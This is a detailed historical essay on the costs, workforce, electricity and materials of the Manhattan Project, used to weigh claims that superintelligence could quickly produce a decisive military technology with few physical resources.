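# The industrial and economic scale of decisive-technology projects, from the Manhattan Project to AI

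## Why the size of past projects matters and how it is measured

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It is the usual example of a project to build a decisive technology, meaning one that gives its first possessor an advantage that rivals cannot offset in time. It employed some 125,000 workers at its height and cost about $2 billion. Historians, government analysts and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence have tried to estimate how large this and similar projects were relative to the economies that supported them. The answer bears on a dispute about whether a very capable AI could produce a decisive technology quickly and with few physical resources.

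### The dispute

The AI in question is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion about it into camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to neutralise an opponent's defences cheaply and at little risk. People in this camp expect it to speed up AI research, widening the leader's margin, and also to speed up the invention and large-scale operation of weapons. The "replacement doctrine" accepts that AI will take over much human work but denies that it will produce a military technology that lets one country prevail over all others.

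It is far from settled which technology would be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest it could be a cyberweapon that wrecks a state's critical infrastructure, a means of locating submerged nuclear submarines, or a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A missile defence would require far more hardware than a cyberweapon, which is mostly code. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the identity of the decisive weapons as an open research question, including whether propaganda and persuasion might be enough, which would require almost no factories.

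Critics object to the idea on several grounds. An article in Lawfare calls the notion of AI as a "wonder weapon" a bad inheritance from the Manhattan Project, and predicts that AI will be closer to a general-purpose technology. The Modern War Institute at West Point stresses that physical testing can become the bottleneck when AI speeds up design. Another objection draws on the history of the bomb. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein suggests that the project was arguably more one of industrial production than of scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the design laboratory at Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". On this view, an AI that supplied all the science would still leave most of the project's work undone.

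Some believers in AI dominance agree that industry matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, expects a decisive military advantage within years, partly because rapidly multiplying robot factories would produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats quantity as a strategic factor in its own right, and warns of an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows rapidly once machines can build more machines without human labour. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a decisive technology needs a large industrial base, and partly about how fast an AI could borrow or build one.

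### Decisive strategic advantage and fast takeoff

A decisive technology is weaker than a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets an even stricter condition, that the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The EA Forum entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, and that what it requires changes over time, since a technology that could have been used to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

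The atomic bomb illustrates the difference between the two terms. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it was the only country with the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost much of its territory, army and manufacturing in 1941–42 and had recovered, so losing a few more cities would hardly have crippled it. Grace found the first scenario plausible but pointed out that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have struggled to do the same. Any advantage would therefore have come from the bomb and the US economy together.

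According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence "fast" if it takes minutes to days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years. For questions about industry, a wider definition of "fast" is more useful, one that includes days, weeks or months, because all of these are short compared with the time it takes to build a large plant. The Manhattan Project, with wartime urgency, went from a bomb that existed only on paper in late 1942 to a test explosion in July 1945.

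### Why the bomb needed factories

Most of that time and money went into producing the bomb's fuel. A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction. In practice, this means uranium-235 or plutonium-239, neither of which can be mined in usable form.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary refining cannot separate them, and a plant must rely on a mass difference of just over 1%. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment, and each pass through the machinery raises it only very slightly. In gaseous diffusion, for instance, pumps push a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, one after another, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. Even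 a plant that wasted nothing would need about 140 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of uranium-235.

In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element, operators can separate it from the uranium chemically. This is still difficult because the irradiated fuel is so radioactive that they must work by remote control behind heavy shielding, and a tonne of fuel contains only a little plutonium.

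Either way, once the physical principle is known, the problem becomes one of throughput. Wellerstein estimates that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to fissile-material plants and 4% to Los Alamos. The physicist Niels Bohr reportedly told Edward Teller that he had always said building the bomb would mean "turning the whole country into a factory".

### What a project spent, borrowed and could have avoided

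People who argue from the Manhattan Project often conflate three measures of its size that can differ widely: what it spent, what existing industry it relied on, and what it would have needed if its builders had known everything in advance.

Spending is the easiest measure to find, but the total depends on the dates and programmes it covers. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1,889,604,000 to the end of 1945. A separate Brookings tally, to August 1945, leaves out the Army Air Forces' programme to modify the B-29 bombers and train their crews.

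A budget is a poor measure of the industrial base, meaning the factories, power, mines, transport, suppliers and skilled workers that a project draws on, whether or not it pays for them. The Manhattan Project could hire DuPont to build plants instead of having to create a chemical company first. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project silver, and the loan added little to its recorded spending. A country without such companies and silver reserves could have spent the same $1.89 billion and still failed to build a bomb.

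Project accounts can't show how much foreknowledge would have saved, but a few items give a rough idea. The Manhattan Project spent $26.8 million on heavy-water plants in case graphite failed as the moderator (the material that slows neutrons) in its reactors. Graphite worked, and the project made no large-scale use of the heavy water during the war. Knowing this beforehand could have saved about 1.4% of the project's total cost. Eliminating Los Alamos entirely would have saved another 4%. Any large savings would have to come from knowing a much cheaper way to make fissile material.

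Cost overruns are weaker evidence here than they look, because perfect foresight would have corrected the Manhattan Project's early estimates but would not by itself have made its plants cheaper. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the science administrator Vannevar Bush guessed $400 million, a fifth of the final cost, when he sought President Roosevelt's approval for an expanded effort. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) cites an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

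### Counting workers

The figure of 125,000 workers is the project's peak employment. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took it from a once-secret personnel report that lists 125,310 workers in June 1944. The project hired far more people in total. From a graph in the same report, Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires to the end of 1946. He estimates about 485,000 up to August 1945, assuming the project replaced roughly 17% of its workers every month.

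Turnover accounts for much of the difference between the peak of 125,310 workers and the cumulative total of 485,000. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, had an average monthly turnover of 20%, a rate at which keeping one job filled for a year takes more than three hires. Some of those hires may have been former workers returning. Wellerstein's figures amount to 0.2% of the American labour force of 53 to 56 million at the peak and about 0.9% cumulatively, so a writer can make the project look nearly four times as large by using the cumulative figure. Peak employment is the better guide to how many workers a country must spare at once. Neither figure measures years of labour or includes the suppliers' own workforces. One reader of Wellerstein's post thought a case could be made for 10% of the American workforce if all the supporting trades were included. He offered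 no data, but his suggestion shows how much the total can depend on which workers are counted.

### Share of GDP: a worked example

Dividing a project's cost by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, makes projects comparable across countries and decades. Writers often get this simple calculation wrong.

In 1944, its costliest year, the project spent $939.4 million. The number comes from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history of the Atomic Energy Commission, in a table that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article on employment. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series puts American GDP for 1944 at $224.4 billion. The share is therefore 0.42%. Other pairings of cost and output give other answers:

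| Spending | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $939 million (1944) | GDP of 1944 | 0.42% |
| $1.89 billion (to end of 1945) | GDP of 1942–45 | 0.23% |
| $1.89 billion (to end of 1945) | GDP of 1942–46 | 0.18% |
| $2.19 billion (to end of 1946) | GDP of 1942–46 | 0.21% |
| $1.89 billion (to end of 1945) | GDP of 1945 alone | 0.83% |

The 0.83% figure is a mistake because it divides several years of spending by one year of output. It circulates nonetheless. For example, *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* describes the $2 billion as almost 1 percent of GDP at the time. The 0.18% figure has a smaller error, since it spreads costs up to 1945 over a period that includes 1946.

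The peak-year share of GDP shows a project's burden on the economy at its height, and the multi-year average shows the burden over its life. Both figures are sound, but readers can confuse them when a writer does not say which is meant. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the Manhattan Project "consumed 0.4%" of GDP, which is correct for 1944 but about twice the average over the whole project. The Congressional Research Service labels its 0.4% as the peak-year share, but a note to its table gives that year as 1946. Spending in 1946 was $281 million, or 0.12% of GDP, so the note must be wrong. Measuring over a shorter period gives an even higher share. A full year of spending at the rate of August 1944, the most expensive month, would have cost 0.6% of GDP.

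The numerator needs the same care. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts NASA's peak spending, which included work other than Apollo, at around 0.8% of GDP, while the Congressional Research Service gives 0.4% for the Apollo Moon programme alone.

A low share of output can also make a project look easier than it was. The United States could build the bomb for 0.42% of a year's output because its economy was so large. The same spending would have been 4.2% of output for an economy a tenth of the size, assuming it could buy every machine and material at American prices.

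Adjusting past spending for inflation shows what the money would buy today, not how much of the economy it took up. The Veterans Breakfast Club puts the Manhattan Project's wartime cost at $30–50 billion in today's money, depending on the conversion. Epoch AI finds that 0.4% of today's GDP is about $122 billion. The GDP-based figure is larger, even though it covers only a single year, because the American economy has grown much faster than prices.

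Average cost per unit is a worse measure. Brookings divides $20 billion, in 1996 dollars, by the four bombs built or nearly built by August 1945 and gets $5 billion each. But by Hewlett and Anderson's division of the costs, about 73% of the money paid for plant, much of which could keep producing, so the fifth bomb did not cost another $5 billion.

### Electricity and materials

Claims about electricity vary even more than claims about money. One claim, from a popular history site quoted below Wellerstein's article on costs, is that Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, used one-seventh of all American electricity. Wellerstein replies that the physicist Cameron Reed checked the generating records and found about 0.9%, some sixteen times less. The lower figure is much more credible because it is based on records, but it does not show whether the project was easy to supply. Power has to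 reach a particular place at a particular time, so a plant that takes under 1% of a nation's output can still take most of its region's spare power.

Price is often a poor measure for materials. In wartime a supplier may have no steel or copper to sell at any price, and access then depends on the government's priority rating, which determines whom the supplier must serve first. Some materials have no market at all. Plutonium had none in 1941 because the reactors to produce it had not been built, and another of Wellerstein's readers remarked that the combined reserves of the world's central banks could not have bought one gram of it.

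## The Manhattan Project: where two billion dollars and half a million workers went

Wellerstein estimates that the American government spent a total of around $15 million on nuclear fission research from 1939 to 1941. In 1944 the Army spent that much on the Manhattan Project every six days. Most of the increase paid for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium plants at Hanford.

### Spending by site

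The standard breakdown of the project's costs comes from Hewlett and Anderson. Brookings reprints their totals for each site through the end of 1945, and Wellerstein also shows how they split each total into "plant" and "operations".

| Site or item | Spending | Share of total | Plant as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all facilities | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
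| – Y-12, electromagnetic separation | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | $156 million | 8% | 65% |
| – Clinton Laboratories, pilot plutonium plant | $27 million | 1% | 44% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | $16 million | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
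| Research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | 1% | 59% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge cost three times as much as Hanford, largely because the Army built plants there for three enrichment methods before anyone knew which would work best at full scale. "Special operating materials" were raw materials for the whole project, mostly uranium but also refined graphite and fluorine. According to Brookings, the yearly cost of each facility is apparently unknown, so historians cannot say how much of the peak spending in 1944 went to each site.

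Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. Hewlett and Anderson's monthly accounts total about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, the month of the two bombings, and do not reach $2.2 billion until the end of 1946.

### Plant and operations

Hewlett and Anderson count $1,382 million as plant and $508 million as operations, but they do not define either term. Wellerstein guesses that plant means start-up and one-off costs, such as construction and big purchases, while operations means day-to-day costs, such as wages and electricity. The research spending supports a broad reading of "plant", since 91% of it is counted as plant and it presumably bought more than buildings. Excluding research lowers the overall plant share only from 73% to 72%.

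Most of the money bought a production system that could go on making bombs. At Hanford, construction and other plant cost $340 million, and running the site until the end of 1945 cost another $50 million. Niels Bohr meant this kind of production system when he spoke of turning the whole country into a factory. At Los Alamos, he reportedly told Teller, "You have done just that."

The 73% share for plant partly reflects when the accounts close. Hanford's first reactor started up in September 1944, so the site's 87% plant share reflects only about fifteen months of operation and would have fallen with each further year of running costs. Haste also made the plant bigger. A government willing to wait longer for its first bomb could have built fewer reactors and let the plutonium accumulate. A slower programme might have needed much less than the $1.38 billion spent on plant to have bombs by the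 summer of 1945.

Wellerstein says that nobody at the time really kept track of what one more bomb would cost, and that the surviving financial records make it hard to work out.

### The workforce

The personnel history of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, lists 125,310 people at work in June 1944, with 84,547 in construction and 40,763 in operations and research. Construction employment had peaked at about 90,000 in April. By November the operators and researchers outnumbered the builders, and in July 1945, the month of the test explosion, they made up 65,984 of the remaining 94,252 workers. Los Alamos had a little over 2,500 people at the end of the war, about 2% of the project's peak workforce.

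According to the District's history, these counts cover construction contractors and the "fixed-fee" supply, operating and research contractors. That would exclude a firm that sold the project pumps or pipe at an agreed price. Wellerstein thinks the subcontracted labour behind the project's raw materials probably involved more people than the 125,000 on its direct staff. He also cites an estimate that the project was using over half of the Army's construction labour in 1943.

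The total of about 485,000 people by August 1945 is much less certain than the peak, because the personnel report gives no separate figure for the war years. Wellerstein chose a constant replacement rate of 17% a month because it came closest to reproducing the 610,000 hires to the end of 1946. He then subtracted the hires that this rate implied for the months after August 1945.

A reader objected that turnover might have jumped once the war ended, which would put the wartime rate below the average and make the estimate too high. Wellerstein agreed that the rate varied a lot, reaching about 42% among Oak Ridge construction workers in November 1945, but kept the average because it was close to the rates at the two biggest sites. The District measured those rates over short periods, 20% at Hanford from April to June 1944 and 17% for Oak Ridge construction from February to April of that year.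 It found a rate of only 6.6% among operators of the Y-12 plant in early 1945. If turnover was as low among operators elsewhere, more of the 610,000 hires came early in the project and fewer came late, which would raise the wartime total. The two corrections have opposite effects, and half a million is a reasonable round number.

The half a million people hired for the Manhattan Project worked on it for an estimated average of about six months each. The Manhattan District's monthly employment totals from April 1944 to July 1945 add up to about 149,000 years of work. If employment grew in a roughly straight line from late 1942 to April 1944, the earlier period adds about 90,000 more, for a total of some 240,000 years. The peak workforce would have needed just under two years to do the same amount of work.

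The project also had trouble keeping workers. At Hanford three people resigned for every one dismissed, and 26% of those who resigned gave their own illness as the reason. Only 2% complained about wages, but take-home pay seems to have mattered more than this implies. In August 1943 the chemical company DuPont, which was building the site, cut the working week from 58 hours to 48, against the advice of General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project. Turnover rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and other scarce trades. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, after which fewer workers left and recruiting improved.

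### Hanford and DuPont

Workers at Hanford loaded uranium metal into large graphite reactors cooled by water from the Columbia River. They then used strong acids to extract the plutonium in a massive chemical plant known as a "canyon". Wellerstein writes that each ton of uranium yielded 225 grams of plutonium, so a kilogram required more than four tons.

Groves wanted DuPont for its experience in scaling up chemistry. The company had made a fortune from nylon by replacing batch production with a continuous process, and according to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was convinced that it could be as ingenious with plutonium. DuPont first agreed to build the pilot plant at Clinton Laboratories without profit, with the government paying all costs and keeping the equipment and patent rights. The pilot plant also trained people for Hanford, and DuPont moved many of its top technical and supervisory staff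 there from other branches of the company. The project's accounts include their salaries but not the years of training DuPont had already given them.

The company was a reluctant partner. In September 1943 it wrote a memorandum recording the scope of the work at Hanford: three reactors, a uranium fuel factory and two huge chemical separation plants. According to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the company also described how the venture could fail and raised the possibility of a catastrophic accident.

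Some of the uncertainty was about basic design. In late 1942 DuPont's engineers reviewed the available plans and ranked helium-cooled reactors first, with heavy water second, liquid bismuth third and ordinary water fourth. According to Atomic Archive, the physicist Enrico Fermi, whose team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago that December, then obtained a higher value for *k* than anyone had expected. *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another, and it must reach 1 for the reaction to sustain itself. A higher *k* means the reaction can continue even though cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons. All three Hanford reactors were cooled with ordinary water.

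Even so, construction was fast. Colonel Franklin Matthias opened a temporary office near the Hanford site on 22 February 1943 with orders to buy half a million acres. Many landowners went to court over the price, and he settled because time mattered more than money. The Wanapum people lost access to their home on the river. Hanford's first small shipments of plutonium reached Los Alamos on 2 February 1945, and larger quantities had followed by May, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The Manhattan District (1946) gives 31 March 1945 as the official end of construction.

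About 44,000 construction workers were at Hanford at the peak. Four strikes there took up 14,699 hours, or 0.012% of potential working time, according to the District's records, which implies a total of about 122 million hours. At 54 hours a week, the peak construction force would take a year to work that many hours. Because the region was sparsely populated, DuPont and the Army turned the farming village of Richland into a town for 12,000 workers and their families, as the National Park Service's *About Hanford* describes, while African American workers had to live in a poorly serviced part of Pasco.

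### The bomb and the rest of the war

According to Wellerstein, the largest American weapons project of the war was the B-29 Superfortress, the long-range bomber that dropped both atomic bombs. It cost about $3 billion to develop and produce. His rougher calculation, from a unit price of $640,000 and 3,970 aircraft, gives $2.5 billion before research and development. The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion, a little under two-thirds of the $3 billion figure.

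The United States spent more on ordinary weapons than on the atomic project. Brookings puts the project's cost through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $31.5 billion for bombs, mines and grenades. The project took about 0.7 percent of the total American war spending, which the Pentagon puts at $288 billion in the money of the time.

These comparisons show how much else the United States could afford at the same time. The atomic budget excludes the Army Air Forces' preparations for dropping the bomb, which covered 46 B-29s, their crews and their support in the Pacific. These preparations cost only $76 million in 1996 dollars, or about $7 million at the time, because the country had already paid for the bomber. A state with the same bomb but no long-range aircraft would have had to develop a way to deliver it, which might have cost more than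 the bomb itself.

### What one known route would have cost

The project paid for several ways of making fissile material because its leaders could not tell in advance which would succeed. By April 1945 it was clear that either of two materials could serve as the bomb's explosive, as Groves (1945) explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. If the leaders had known this in 1942, they could have chosen one material and saved the cost of the other.

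The following estimates are arithmetic on Hewlett and Anderson's figures, not a historian's reconstruction. A builder who chose only plutonium would have needed Hanford, Clinton Laboratories, Los Alamos, materials, research and overhead, which together cost $701 million, or 37% of what the United States spent by the end of 1945. Choosing only uranium and dropping Hanford, Clinton Laboratories and the heavy-water plants would have saved much less.

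| What the builder pays for | Cost | Share of actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the project bought | $1,890 million | 100% |
| Uranium route, with all shared costs | $1,446 million | 77% |
| Plutonium route, with all shared costs | $701 million | 37% |
| Plutonium route, without the pilot plant and general research | $605 million | 32% |
| Plutonium route, without materials, general research or overhead | $491 million | 26% |

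The $701 million estimate for the plutonium route is crude because it includes all the spending on materials, research and overhead, although the uranium plants used a large part of them. Removing these three items gives $491 million, which is too low because reactors need uranium and graphite. The estimate also includes the full cost of Los Alamos, which designed the uranium bomb as well. But it leaves out Oak Ridge's headquarters and central utilities, some of which Clinton Laboratories presumably used.

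Plutonium was the cheaper fuel, but it required a more difficult bomb. Enriched uranium works in a "gun-type" design, which fires one piece of material into another. In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope whose stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together. The laboratory had to develop implosion instead, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. To save the roughly $1.2 billion the project spent on its uranium plants and heavy water, a builder would have needed to know both that a reactor could make plutonium and how to make implosion work.

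A builder who knew all this and relied on Hanford alone would still have had fewer bombs by August 1945. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the test device and the Nagasaki bomb, but the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from Oak Ridge. Matching the project's output by that date would have required a larger or earlier Hanford, which would have cost more than $701 million.

The remaining bill is still large by the standards of the time. Bush's early estimate of $400 million was meant to cover several enrichment plants, at least one industrial reactor and the facilities for extracting plutonium. Hanford alone cost nearly that much. Its schedule leaves less room for savings than its budget, because even with a route that worked, the backing of a wartime government and first call on scarce labour and materials, it took 23 months from Matthias's arrival to the first delivery of plutonium.

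## Oak Ridge: the electricity, silver and construction needed to enrich uranium

In September 1942 General Groves approved the purchase of about 59,000 acres of farmland along the Clinch River in Tennessee, 20 miles west of Knoxville. The site, which became Oak Ridge, was to hold the Manhattan Project's uranium plants. Builders arrived in October, before anyone knew whether any method of enrichment would work on an industrial scale.

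### Why the plants were so large

The two main plants were large for opposite reasons. Y-12 used calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed at the University of California, Berkeley. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field in a vacuum tank. The field bends their paths, and the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly, so a collector can catch it separately. One pass separates the isotopes well, but a calutron can process only a thin stream of atoms. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN*, early plans called for 2,000 sources and collectors to produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, or a twentieth of a gram from each.

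K-25 used gaseous diffusion, which can process far more uranium at once but enriches it only slightly at each step. The plant had 2,892 stages in series, each with its own pumps, heat exchangers and controls, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. Laid end to end, the equipment would have stretched about 20 miles, and all of it had to be nearly leak-free.

Further physics research would not have made either plant much smaller, because the small difference in mass between the isotopes is fixed. A much smaller plant would have needed a different method. One candidate was the gas centrifuge. Scientists in 1940 thought it about as promising as gaseous diffusion, but the project never built a full-scale centrifuge plant.

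### The three plants

| Plant | Method | Cost to end of 1945 | Size | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | Calutrons | $478 million | 9 main buildings and some 200 others, with nearly 80 acres of floor space | Nearly all calutrons dismantled by end of 1946 |
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 54 joined four-storey buildings in a U half a mile long | Ran until 1964 |
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | $16 million | 2,142 columns, each 48 feet high | Shut down in September 1945 |

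Work on Y-12 began in February 1943 without a pilot plant. The calutrons stood in "racetracks", so called because the first ones were oval. A first stage called Alpha fed a second called Beta. That summer Robert Oppenheimer warned from Los Alamos that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as previously estimated, so Groves doubled the size of the complex.

The first racetrack failed soon after starting up in the autumn. Tanks leaked and shifted out of line under the force of the magnets, welds broke, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the coils. Groves shut the racetrack down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four Alpha racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Better physics would not have prevented these equipment failures, though it might have corrected the estimate of the bomb's needs sooner.

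The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant* gives the plant's total cost as almost $573 million, although the construction, operating and research costs it lists add up to only about $560 million. The total is higher than the figure in the table mainly because it includes costs from 1946.

President Roosevelt approved K-25 in December 1942 at an estimated construction cost of $100 million. Hewlett and Anderson record plant costs of $458 million, more than four and a half times the estimate. The builders moved almost 3 million cubic yards of earth to level the site and fitted 130,000 instruments and half a million specialised valves. They started without a satisfactory barrier, the porous material on which the whole process depended. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the plant was a third complete before the engineers solved the problem.

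Construction of K-25 began with its powerhouse because generating equipment took a long time to obtain. The powerhouse was also a hedge, since the Army could sell it to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that ran the region's dams, if gaseous diffusion failed.

S-50, a late addition, used a Naval Research Laboratory method in which a difference in temperature partly separates the isotopes. Groves heard about the Navy's work through Los Alamos and ordered a plant built in less than three months, a deadline so tight that only one contractor bid, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*. The contractor finished in 69 days, the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Oak Ridge* reports, but the plant used too much power for the little enrichment it achieved.

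### How the plants came to run in series

The Army had expected K-25 to supply well-enriched uranium directly to the Beta racetracks at Y-12. By the spring of 1944 the barrier problem had ruined this plan, and K-25 seemed likely to deliver only slightly enriched material. Y-12's own output was well below expectations. Groves concluded that no single plant would produce enough uranium-235 in time and that he would have to combine them.

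S-50 enriched the uranium slightly, K-25 enriched it further, and Y-12 completed the enrichment. Y-12's Alpha racetracks needed extensive changes to handle K-25's product. *Progress at Oak Ridge* describes the complicated feed schedule that Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who headed the Manhattan District, worked out to get the most from all three plants. During the winter of 1944–45, nine Alpha and three Beta racetracks were running, still below their design potential but much more reliably. The Beta racetracks produced the uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb.

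Y-12 lost its purpose soon afterwards. K-25 ran continuously, needed fewer people and could operate at a tenth of Y-12's cost, according to the Oak Ridge historian Ray Smith in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The K-25 Plant*. By the end of 1946 the Army had dismantled all nine of Y-12's Alpha racetracks and six of its eight Beta racetracks. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 through the decades* records a fall in employment from 22,482 in August 1945 to 2,440 in May 1947.

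A builder who had known in 1942 how to make K-25's barrier could have skipped the other two plants. Subtracting their cost from the $1,446 million estimated earlier for a uranium-only project leaves about $950 million, half of what the United States spent. This is probably too low, because K-25 still depended on Y-12 for the final enrichment in 1945 and would have needed more stages to replace it. The Army opened a second diffusion plant, K-27, in January 1946. But the barrier is still one of the clearer cases in which knowledge alone would have saved money and time, since engineers were still struggling with it in late 1944 while much of the building stood idle.

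### The one-seventh claim

The claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of American electricity comes from Nichols's 1987 autobiography, and a Department of Energy booklet on the project repeated it. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found this improbable for a single site when the rest of American industry was also running at full capacity, and checked it against the records.

He began with the site's busiest month. According to the historian Vincent Jones, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945. The month has 744 hours, so the average load was

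200,000,000 kWh ÷ 744 h ≈ 269,000 kW, or 269 megawatts.

This is consistent with another of Jones's figures, that by the middle of 1945 the site's transmission equipment could provide up to 310 megawatts, of which 200 were for Y-12. Reed then took national generation from the *Statistical Abstract of the United States*. It averaged 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year from 1943 to 1945, or about 22.7 billion a month. Oak Ridge's share was therefore

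200 million ÷ 22,700 million ≈ 0.0088, or about 0.9%.

Oak Ridge could not have used one-seventh of the country's electricity, even if TVA, which supplied most of its power, had cut off all its other customers. One-seventh of national generation would have been more than 3.2 billion kilowatt-hours a month, an average load of nearly 4,400 megawatts. The entire TVA system had a capacity of only 2,507 megawatts in August 1945.

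Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the TVA system, not the nation. Oak Ridge's 310 megawatts were just over 12% of TVA's capacity, or about one-eighth, which is close enough to one-seventh to make Reed's guess plausible.

The figure of 200 million kilowatt-hours is somewhat uncertain. The Manhattan District's *Clinton Engineer Works, Central Facilities* appears to give 300 million for the same month, although the typescript is hard to read. If 300 million is correct, Oak Ridge would have used 1.3% of national electricity generation, and the figure of one-seventh would still be about eleven times too high.

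Y-12, the largest user of electricity, consumed just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and the end of July 1945. Reed calculates that this was about 100 times the energy the Hiroshima bomb released. The total excludes electricity for the other two plants and steam for S-50.

### The power system behind the plants

Electricity was a very small part of the project's cost. According to the Manhattan District, Oak Ridge used about 4.6 billion kilowatt-hours from October 1943 to December 1946, at a cost of $18.3 million, or 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The town used only 7% of the electricity. The total bill, which includes a full year after the war, equaled about 1.5% of what the site had cost by the end of 1945.

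But electricity strongly influenced where the plants could go. The Army estimated that it would need 100 to 150 megawatts and considered sites near Chicago, near Shasta Dam in California and in Washington State. According to the District's history, the need for abundant and continuous power, more than any other requirement, led the Army to the Tennessee Valley. The eventual supply was 310 megawatts, more than double the upper estimate.

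TVA could meet this demand because it was expanding quickly. Its capacity rose from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942 to 2,507 in August 1945, and Oak Ridge's 310 megawatts would have absorbed about 30% of the increase. TVA names the aluminium industry, which supplied aircraft makers, as its other critically important wartime customer. It built Cherokee Dam in 16 months and Douglas Dam in just over 12. The Army paid by the kilowatt-hour to use a regional system of dams, transmission lines and experienced engineers that the project did not have to create.

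A builder without such a system would have needed more generating capacity than the K-25 powerhouse, the largest steam-electric power station built up to that time. The powerhouse had a capacity of 238 megawatts, and the average load in August 1945 was 269 megawatts.

### Silver in place of copper

The magnets at Y-12 needed more copper than the Army could get. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury had plenty of it. TIME's *Silver in Overalls* reported during the war that the government held about 42,000 tons of unused silver, accumulated under a New Deal buying programme, in addition to 46,800 tons it had already turned into money.

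The Treasury lent the project 14,700 tons of silver, valued at $600 million, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Our Hidden Past*. This was about a third of the unused stock. Inside Science reports Reed's calculation that a cube of all the borrowed silver would have measured 35 feet on each side. Reed recounts in *Bullion to B-fields* that between October 1942 and September 1944, contractors melted down the bars and cast them into pieces for the magnet coils and for the busbars, the heavy conductors that carried current around the racetracks.

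At $600 million, the silver was worth more than the total recorded cost of Y-12 to the end of 1945. That valuation is probably too high, since TIME's figure of $1,325 million for the entire buying programme would put the cost of 14,700 tons at no more than about $464 million.

Nearly all of the silver was returned. The 67 tons that stayed at Y-12 long after the war, less than half a percent of the total, remained in use until 1970 in equipment that separated isotopes for medical research.

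The exchange worked well because silver could replace copper in the magnets and the Treasury's stock was idle, so borrowing it took nothing from another weapons programme. The magnet coils did not consume the metal, so the Treasury could lend the silver instead of giving it up. Few of the project's other inputs had all these advantages. Electricity could not be returned after use, and there was no idle reserve of skilled electricians in 1943.

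The silver let work on Y-12 continue, but other shortages followed. *Construction of Y-12* describes a persistent lack of electronic tubes, generators, regulators and other equipment, which became the most serious threat to Groves's deadline. The government had 15,000 tons of silver to use in place of copper, but it had no comparable stock of substitutes for these manufactured goods.

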